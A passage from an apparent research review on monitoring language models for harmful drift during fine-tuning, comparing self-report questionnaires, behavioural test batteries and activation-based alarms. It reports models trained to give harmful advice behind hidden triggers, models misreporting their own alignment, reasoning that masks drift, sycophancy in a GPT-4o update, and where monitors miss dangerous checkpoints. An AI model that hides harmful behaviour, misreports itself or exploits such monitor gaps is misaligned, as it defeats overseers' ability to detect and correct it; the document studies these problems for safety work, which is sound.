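| Standard reporting module | 44–72% |
| New reporting module | 52–73% |

The reporting modules are small add-ons that the researchers trained on examples of models whose shifts they had already measured. The modules clearly beat the unaided models but sometimes barely beat a constant answer. The new module reached 51.9%, compared with 51.0% for the constant answer, on Gemma models and categories that were both absent from its training.

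A constant answer can be accurate without detecting anything, so Yoshida and colleagues also used macro-F1, a score that gives the three directions equal weight. A constant answer that is right a fraction p of the time gets a macro-F1 of 2p / (3(1 + p)), which is 15% when p is 29%. In one condition, the unaided Gemma models were right 29% of the time and had a macro-F1 of 18%. The other conditions look much the same, which suggests that the unaided models mostly gave the same answer whatever had happened to them.

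This result suggests that asking a model how it has changed works poorly, but a regression test doesn't require that question. A fine-tuned model has no access to the original, so it has nothing to compare itself with. Health researchers have a milder version of this problem when they ask patients how much they have improved, because people remember their earlier state poorly and tend to infer the change from how they feel now. With a questionnaire given twice, researchers ask only about the present and calculate the change from the two sets of scores.

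The result still weakens the defence a little. If training had made a model noticeably more likely to describe itself as risky, its answers about how its safety had changed should have reflected some of that.

These 213 models would be a very good test of a trait questionnaire. A researcher could give the questionnaire to each fine-tuned model and its original, then correlate the differences in scores with the measured shifts in safety. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.2, and the sample includes models whose safety hardly moved. The shifts are also realistic in size. Yoshida and colleagues call a shift of 0.60 points substantial, while the trivia training in Vaugrante and colleagues' study raised harm by about 2.5 points on a similar five-point scale, though that study used a harsher scoring method.

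### Behaviour that a model does not mention

Some fine-tuned models misbehave only under particular conditions. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) trained a Qwen3-14B model, much like the trivia models above, on trivia questions with confidently wrong answers. It then gave false answers to other questions, but only under certain system prompts. They trained another model to slip a poisonous ingredient into fish recipes, and it then gave dangerous advice when a prompt mentioned the sea. They asked each model 100 general questions about its own behaviour, five times each, and neither model described its behaviour correctly in any of its 500 replies.

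The GPT-4.1 models trained on wrong trivia answers did rate themselves as harmful, so the two studies seem to disagree. The studies differ in the models they used, in whether the harmful behaviour needed a trigger, and in the form of the question. A forced choice between "harmless" and "harmful" might have shown something that open questions missed. A trait questionnaire falls between the two, since it forces an answer but doesn't name the behaviour. Harmful behaviour that is hidden behind a trigger is the worrying kind for a developer, because ordinary behavioural tests can miss it too.

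Kutsyk and Zieliński train a separate reporting module for each model, on that model's own fine-tuning data, to make the model describe what it has learned. An earlier design had to work on unfamiliar models, and it gave more false reports as a result. Across eight fine-tuned models, 59% of its replies described a distinctive behaviour that the model did not have, compared with 29% for Kutsyk and Zieliński's modules.

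They also used their module to see when self-report appears during training. They trained a model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a certain marker, and saved five checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they measured how reliably the marker switched the model to French, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (French whenever the marker was present and never otherwise). They also measured the share of the 100 questions for which at least one of five answers described the habit.

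| Training step | Strength of the French habit | Questions with a correct report |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00 | At most 8% |
| 100 | 0.26 | At most 8% |
| 120 onwards | 0.70 or more | More than half |

The modules trained on the same French examples at every checkpoint, so if they had merely repeated their training data, correct reports would have appeared from the start. Instead, they appeared once the model had acquired the habit. This is good evidence that a self-report can reflect the model's state. It is less encouraging for early warning, because at step 100 the marker already had about a quarter of its full effect and the reports had barely begun.

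Unlike a fixed questionnaire, Kutsyk and Zieliński's instrument was a module built anew for each checkpoint using the fine-tuning data, so part of the jump could come from the module and not from the model. Without the module, the model did not report the habit at all.

### Reports that lag behind choices

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, tracked a model's unaided reports during training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, each with hidden preferences. One character might care a great deal about a washing machine's noise and little about its price. The model saw only pairs of products and the right choice for each pair. In separate conversations, the researchers asked it how heavily it had weighed each of five features, from −100 to 100. They did not train it on these reports.

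The researchers used the model's choices to infer the weights it actually applied. They correlated these weights with the character's hidden preferences to measure how well the model had learned the task. They also correlated them with the weights the model reported, a correlation they call faithfulness.

| Checkpoint | Choices match the preferences | Reports match the choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
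| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

By checkpoint 1,000 the model chose well, but its reports of how it chose were barely accurate. Two thousand steps later its choices were slightly better and its reports had become accurate, although the training did not reward accurate reports.

The researchers suggest that the delay depends on where the model stores the preferences. When they removed the effects of fine-tuning layer by layer from 32B, which has 64 layers, they found that the later checkpoint relied on layers five or six places earlier than the first one did. They think the preferences have to sit early enough for the model's existing mechanisms for verbal description to use them. An experiment on the 14-billion-parameter model supports this. When they trained all 40 layers, the model never learned to report its preferences accurately, but its reports were markedly better when they trained only the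 first 10, 15 or 20.

Self-reports don't always lag behind choices. Two smaller Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, learned the choices well but ended up with negative faithfulness, so their reports tended to point the wrong way. In Google's Gemma 4 31B, reports either improved along with choices or stayed poor. When the researchers let the 32B Qwen model reason before answering, faithfulness stayed fairly high throughout training, with no early drop. A developer therefore can't correct for the delay by assuming it lasts a fixed number of steps.

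In this study, the model reported the preferences of invented characters as numerical weights, which is quite different from reporting how agreeable it is with its users. But the study has an advantage over most work on self-report because the researchers drew the preferences at random, so the model could not have guessed them from common sense.

### When the link itself changes

Faithfulness corresponds to the slope b in the score equation S = a + bθ + e. If the slope changes during training, the timing of a score change is weak evidence of when the behaviour changed. Suppose θ is the share of a model's replies that are harmful, the offset a is zero, and the slope falls early in training and then recovers, as faithfulness did in the Qwen model.

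| Checkpoint | Harmful replies | Slope | Self-rated harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 0.8 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 0.2 | 12% |
| 3,000 | 60% | 0.8 | 48% |

By checkpoint 1,000, harmful replies have risen by 50 points and the self-rating by 4. The self-rating then rises by another 36 points while behaviour stays the same. The developer gets the alarm 2,000 steps late and will probably look for the cause in the wrong batch of training data. If the slope turns negative, as the reports of the two smaller Qwen models suggest it can, the self-rating falls while harmful replies increase.

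In the corrected trivia models, by contrast, self-ratings recovered before behaviour did. A developer relying on self-ratings would end the repair too soon in this case, and would build on a harmful checkpoint for longer than necessary if the ratings worsened only after the behaviour did.

Training can also make a model's self-reports follow its behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to say whether and how its answer would change without a cue, such as a hint in an exam question. They based the training explanations on the original model's behaviour and added a penalty to discourage that behaviour from drifting. It drifted a little anyway, so in some cases the old and new behaviour called for different explanations. Although all the training examples described the old behaviour, the model's explanation in those cases matched its new behaviour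 79% of the time for exam hints, 82% for moral judgements of stories from a web forum, and 63% for refusals.

Without the penalty, the behaviour drifted further, and the explanations fitted the original model better than the current one. In a separate test with exam hints, the researchers regenerated the explanations at every step and made a chosen share of them wrong. The model learned to explain itself only when at least about 70% of the explanations matched its behaviour at the time.

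The explanations also kept tracking the model's behaviour when Guo and colleagues mixed in other training, including empathetic dialogue that makes models more sycophantic. The researchers suggest that developers could use such explanations to monitor side effects of post-training with few resources. When they took all the examples from a Llama model, which agreed with Qwen's own explanations in only 53% of cases, Qwen's accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%, but it still described itself better than it described either original model.

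Each of these models learned to explain one narrow kind of decision, and nobody has shown that the same training would make answers to questionnaire items such as "Have a soft heart" track a model's behaviour. The training would also make the questionnaire more work to use, since someone has to record behaviour to produce the examples.

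## Questionnaires compared with behavioural tests and internal readings

If a developer has to record a model's behaviour before trusting its self-reports, they could skip the self-reports and test behaviour at every checkpoint. The questionnaire is then worth using only if it takes far fewer resources than a behavioural test or detects something the test misses. Kaplan's study is the best alternative to compare the questionnaire with, because it uses the same before-and-after design.

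### A behavioural test for the same job

Kaplan wrote sets of questions called batteries. The first tests for self-interest by checking whether a model turns down resources, access or autonomy that its task does not need. It has 30 questions, each worded six ways, and the model answers each of the 180 prompts twice. A second battery of the same size tests whether the model accepts being stopped or modified, and a third uses 35 harmful requests from an existing benchmark. A separate language model sorts each reply into categories, one of which counts as aligned. The score is the percentage of aligned replies, and drift is the change in that percentage.

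To create drift of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions. Qwen can reason step by step before it answers, and Llama has no such phase. Kaplan varied the share of questions with subtly harmful answers from 0% to 100% and kept the questions and the amount of training the same.

The control was a version trained only on correct advice. This training lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 points from the unmodified model's level in Llama, and by 31 points in Qwen with its reasoning off. A developer who used only the unmodified model as the baseline for a harmful fine-tune would have attributed this drop to the harmful answers too.

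The null tests compared two samples from the same version, for each of 40 versions of the models. The two samples' self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. Most of this noise came from the models' own randomness and only 2–16% from the AI judge, so adding questions would improve precision more than improving the judge.

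With 30 questions, the smallest detectable drift was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on and about 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off. The starting score explains much of the gap. If a model gives the aligned answer with probability p, the variance of one reply is p(1 − p). This is 0.05 at 95%, roughly where Qwen with reasoning started, and 0.23 at 63%, roughly where Llama started, so the standard deviation of Llama's replies is more than twice as large. Kaplan also found that readings of the same model on different servers could differ by up to 3 points, as much as the smallest drift the test can detect.

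In Kaplan's preliminary run, self-interest fell by 18 points, but the overall score missed this change, falling by only 2.6 points (interval −8.2 to +2.4). *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found in a larger sample of eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets that low overall rates of misalignment could also hide large shifts in single behaviours.

### Drift that reasoning hides

Kaplan's main finding concerns Qwen's reasoning setting. The table shows the change in aligned answers on self-interest, in percentage points relative to the control.

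| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not trained |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not trained |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

The version trained on 75% harmful data looks unchanged when tested only with reasoning on. On medical questions kept out of training, it gave harmful answers 2% of the time with reasoning and 42% without.

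A little reasoning hides most of the change. In a separate experiment, the 75% version showed a drift of 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after 256 tokens (words or word fragments) of reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots also seemed to hide some of the drift, though that result is less certain.

Fewer than 2% of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, may have mainly changed how the model answers directly, or that reasoning may restore the effect of the original safety training. Reasoning also brought the control close to 100% aligned, which left less room for differences to show, but this ceiling can't explain a 30-point gap.

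The result comes from two small models, with a single training run at most doses. It is still a problem for anyone who tests a model in only one setting, because operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money. Reasoning before choosing a number from 1 to 5 might return a model to its old character in the same way. This is a guess, because Kaplan did not use a trait questionnaire, but a developer can easily check it.

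Like a questionnaire, the battery has the weakness that models can easily recognise it as a test. Two AI judges rated the prompts 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like a test. Answers to the prompts that looked most like a test did not drift less, but this is weak evidence about a model that deliberately hides drift.

### Readings taken inside the model

A developer who has the weights can also look at activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors for this purpose in 2025. The method starts from a plain-language description of a trait and takes the difference between the average activations of two groups, one showing the trait and one not (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). That difference is a direction in the model's activations, and the developer can measure how far training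 moves the model along it.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, follow seven traits at once: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they gave the original model five instructions that embody it and five that contradict it, each with 30 questions. With h⁺ and h⁻ as the average activations under the two kinds of instruction, the direction is

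d = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

where the denominator scales d to length 1. At each checkpoint, they run 115 neutral prompts, average the activations into h, and compute the reading s = h · d. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show the calculation. If d is (0.6, 0.8) and training moves h from (3, 1) to (3, 2), the reading rises from 2.6 to 3.4.

The researchers then train a statistical model to predict the rate of misaligned replies from the seven changes, and raise an alarm when the prediction exceeds 6%. They tested this on 468 checkpoints of four models, fine-tuned on data not used to build the alarm. A behavioural test classed 217 of the checkpoints as dangerous. The alarm missed 4 of these (1.8%) and went off for 2.0% of the safe ones. A single persona vector for "evil" missed 3.7% of the dangerous checkpoints but raised false alarms for 25.5% of the safe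 ones.

The alarm gave little advance warning. Of 24 dangerous training runs, it went off before the behaviour crossed the limit in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. Its advantage is that it takes less compute, since the model only reads the prompts and writes nothing.

Kaplan applied the same readings to the medical fine-tunes. For Qwen, the power-seeking reading rose steadily with the share of harmful data. At 75% harmful data it had covered 71% of its full shift, while the model's answers with reasoning on showed no change. But training on correct advice alone moved this reading about twice as much as adding harmful content did. Retraining with another seed changed some readings by up to about 20% of the full shift.

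Nghiem and colleagues met the same problem when they trained models on matched pairs of safe and reckless stories about extreme sports. The safe stories moved the readings 72% as far as the reckless ones did in Llama, and 65% as far in Qwen. The combined alarm still raised few false alarms (0.9%) because, unlike a single trait reading or score, it uses the pattern across all seven traits and was trained on labelled examples to recognise harmful drift.

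That learning also limits the alarm. It missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints when the researchers trained all the weights instead of a small add-on. On a larger Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint without adjustment and 16% after recalibration. It never went off for models that were already misaligned when the monitoring began. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found less orderly internal changes, which rose and fell throughout training whether the model was becoming more aligned or less.

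Internal readings also require access to the weights, which an outsider testing a company's chatbot doesn't have. The outsider can use only questionnaires and behavioural tests, while a developer can use all three. Some internal readings measure something other than change between versions. For example, *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a model slips out of its assistant character during a conversation, which can happen without any training.

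### What the tests cost

Giving the 44-statement Big Five Inventory in 20 orders takes 880 single-digit answers. One of Kaplan's larger batteries takes 360 replies and 360 calls to a judge. The token estimates in the table are based on 100 tokens per prompt, 300 per reply without reasoning, and 600 for the judge to read per reply. The questionnaire estimate is also based on the assumption that the server does not reprocess the earlier conversation for each answer.

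The table assumes 3,000 tokens per reply with reasoning. When Kaplan capped the control's reasoning, 61% of runs hit a cap of 1,024 tokens and 37% hit a cap of 4,096, so a typical run falls between the two. The table also assumes prices of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written.

| Test of one checkpoint | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, no reasoning | 88,000 | 880 | $0.18 |
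| Questionnaire, 500 tokens of reasoning per answer | 88,000 | 441,000 | $4.58 |
| Battery, no reasoning | 252,000 | 108,000 | $1.58 |
| Battery, with reasoning | 252,000 | 1,080,000 | $11.30 |
| Internal readings | 11,500 | 0 | $0.02 |

The questionnaire costs about one-ninth as much as the battery without reasoning and about one-sixtieth as much as the battery with reasoning. It is cheaper because the model answers each item with a single digit. If the model reasons for even 500 tokens before each digit, the questionnaire costs more than the battery without reasoning. Internal readings cost less than either for anyone who has the model's weights.

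For 100 checkpoints, the questionnaire would cost $18 and the battery between $158 and $1,130. Running all three batteries with reasoning both on and off would cost about $2,800. These sums hardly matter to a company that trains large models and pays people to examine them, but they matter more to someone who screens thousands of fine-tuned models from a public site or wants a reading every few training steps.

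Preparing and calibrating the tests takes more work. Someone has to write and check the questions for a battery, and Kaplan also had reviewers label 60 replies to verify the judge. Using an existing trait questionnaire saves the work of writing questions, but only once. To learn which score changes matter, the developer would still have to compare scores with behaviour across many fine-tunes. Nghiem and colleagues needed 48 training runs with behavioural test results to calibrate their alarm. The control fine-tune adds a training run whichever test the developer uses.

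### What an alarm is worth

Suppose that 5 of 100 checkpoints have drifted harmfully, and that a questionnaire flags 60% of those and 5% of the sound ones. On average it would flag 3 drifted checkpoints and 4.75 sound ones, so about 39% of its flags would be correct. About 92 checkpoints would pass, including 2 that had drifted, so a checkpoint that passed would have about a 2% chance of harmful drift, down from 5% before the test.

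With π for the share of checkpoints that have drifted, c for the share of those that the test catches and f for the false alarm rate,

share of alarms that are real = πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

chance of drift after a pass = π(1 − c) / (π(1 − c) + (1 − π)(1 − f))

The first figure depends heavily on π. If only one checkpoint in 100 has drifted, about 11% of the alarms are real.

The 60% catch rate is an assumption, and it is probably too high. With the noise assumed earlier and averages of 20 runs, the test detects a true fall of 0.2 points about 56% of the time and a fall of 0.1 points about 18% of the time. It would catch harmful drifts at these rates only if they all lowered the score, and evidence from fine-tuned models indicates that some don't.

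In the previous section's examples, the Short Dark Triad detected all four kinds of harmful fine-tune by Lulla and colleagues, whose models had trained on similar questionnaires. But scores on the moral questionnaire that Vaugrante and colleagues used moved in the wrong direction for the code-trained models.

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* tested six harmful fine-tunes of a Qwen model by showing them descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asking which they resembled. The three trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned one in 96–100% of runs. The three trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice chose the aligned one every time, although two of them were among the most harmful.

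The experiment's results also depended on the question asked. When the same six models rated themselves between 0 (aligned) and 1 (misaligned), the three that had called themselves aligned scored 0.28 to 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. A limit of 0.2 would have flagged all six. However, the researchers did not report these ratings for a model fine-tuned on harmless data in the same fields, so the number of false alarms at that limit is unknown.

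The questionnaire detects about 30% of harmful drifts if half of them lower the score by 0.2 and the other half don't change it. The table shows what this and other detection rates would mean, assuming throughout that 5 in 100 checkpoints have drifted.

| Test | Drift caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real | Chance of drift after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, every drift caught | 100% | 5% | 51% | 0% |
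| Questionnaire, first example | 60% | 5% | 39% | 2.2% |
| Questionnaire, half the drifts leave no trace | 30% | 5% | 24% | 3.7% |
| Questionnaire, score unrelated to behaviour | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5.0% |
| Questionnaire, harmless training also shifts scores | 60% | 20% | 14% | 2.6% |
| Persona vector for "evil" | 96% | 26% | 17% | 0.3% |
| Seven-trait internal alarm | 98% | 2% | 72% | 0.1% |

The last two rows use the rates that Nghiem and colleagues measured, which apply only to fine-tunes like theirs. The row on harmless training matters because a null test sets the false alarm rate for an unchanged model, and every real checkpoint has changed. If ordinary training shifts trait scores as it does internal readings, the false alarm rate will be higher than 5%.

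Repeating the questionnaire at later checkpoints may not reveal a problem that did not show up the first time, because a misaligned model could call itself aligned in every run.

Running the battery with reasoning enabled on all 100 checkpoints costs $1,130. Running the questionnaire on all of them and the battery only on those it flags costs about $106. In the first example, this saves about $1,020 but leaves two drifted checkpoints unexamined, a saving of roughly $500 for each one missed. A hobbyist might accept that trade, but a company whose model has millions of users should run the battery on every checkpoint and treat the questionnaire as an extra.

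### A design that would make the questionnaire useful

A questionnaire could supplement other tests by picking up changes in areas that nobody thought to test. A developer who uses one this way should make most of the decisions before training starts. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) tried regression tests on successive Claude models with pass marks chosen by intuition. They warn that strict limits of this kind cause false alarms and loose ones hide serious regressions. Kaplan's earlier work on running models more efficiently fixed its equivalence bounds in advance, but the drift study calculated them after the experiments and acknowledges this as a limitation.

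The developer first chooses a pool of statements and keeps it fixed. The pool needs at least ten statements per trait, half forward-keyed and half reverse-keyed, along with a private reworded copy. The developer then randomly draws twenty combinations of wording, statement order and answer format once, and reuses them at every checkpoint. Presenting each statement in a fresh conversation is better still, and the combinations then don't need to include statement order.

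Next, the developer sets limits for each trait, based on a null test of the starting model. The limits should be two-sided, because a rise in a trait that sounds desirable can also be a problem. The developer should write down what will happen when a score crosses its limit, for example that the checkpoint will not be released until it has had a full behavioural evaluation.

Before relying on questionnaire scores, the developer should check that they respond to harmful training at all. A good way to do this is to follow Kaplan's graded doses, fine-tuning copies of the model on data that is 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% harmful, on several subjects, and giving each copy the questionnaire. If a trait score stays flat while the score on the behavioural tests falls by 30 points, the developer should leave that trait out of the test. This trial takes a few small training runs and is more informative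 than published correlations.

During training, a new fine-tune should be compared with a matched copy trained on harmless data, like Kaplan's control. Training a copy is practical for a fine-tune on 6,000 examples, but it would double the compute needed for a long reinforcement-learning run. For such a run, the developer could instead record how far the scores moved in past updates that turned out well, and set the limits outside that range.

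Both versions should run on the same server, and a model that can reason should answer with reasoning on and with it off. If the scores differ between the two settings, the score without reasoning more closely reflects the effect of training, while the score with reasoning is closer to what most users will see. With reasoning on, each statement should also be presented more than once under every prompt.

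A developer who uses questionnaires should still run a battery of behavioural tests, at minimum on every flagged checkpoint and on a random sample of those that passed. Without the sample, nobody would find out how much drift the questionnaire misses. In the first example, two drifted checkpoints are among the roughly 92 that passed. A random sample of ten has only about a 21% chance of including at least one of them, but over ten such training runs the chance rises to about 90%. Kaplan also advises keeping every reply so that a better judge can score the old ones later.

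A developer with access to the weights should also take internal readings at every checkpoint, since they take almost no extra work once they are calibrated.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o

This design could be tried on a real case, an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. It had done well in the company's usual tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy.

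OpenAI thinks that several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, combined to cause the problem, although each had looked beneficial alone. Testing each change separately could therefore have missed it, whatever the test. Testers would have had to give the questionnaire to the model with all the changes combined and compare its answers with those of the previous release.

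The company's accounts include no trait scores for either version, so we can only guess what a questionnaire would have shown. The obvious trait to check is agreeableness. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had 13 small models play 275 characters, rate each character on 40 agreeableness statements, and respond to users who wanted agreement with their opinions. In nine models, the more agreeable characters gave in to users more often, with correlations of up to 0.87. In GPT-OSS 20B, the only OpenAI model tested, the correlation was −0.48.

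The characters came from prompts, not training, so the study shows that many models associate agreeable people with giving in, but not that a model trained into sycophancy would rate itself as more agreeable. By contrast, Han and colleagues' result from an earlier section was that an agreeable character raised the models' self-rated agreeableness but left their sycophancy almost unchanged.

According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the update was meant to improve the model's default personality, so a rise in its agreeableness score might have been taken as a success. If the earlier version already rated itself near the top of the scale, the score could not have risen much. A rise would have counted as a warning only if the test had a limit, set beforehand, on change in either direction.

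A direct test looks more promising. Kaplan's preliminary battery included questions on whether a model sticks to a correct answer when a user pushes back. A fuller set could add prompts from users who want approval for a reckless plan or encouragement in their anger, which is closer to what went wrong in April. By the estimates above, 360 such replies from each version, with reasoning off, would have cost about three dollars in total. The questionnaire might still have given the uneasy testers a number to support their warning. But OpenAI had already set that warning aside because the trial users were happy, and it might have dismissed a modest rise in agreeableness for the same reason.
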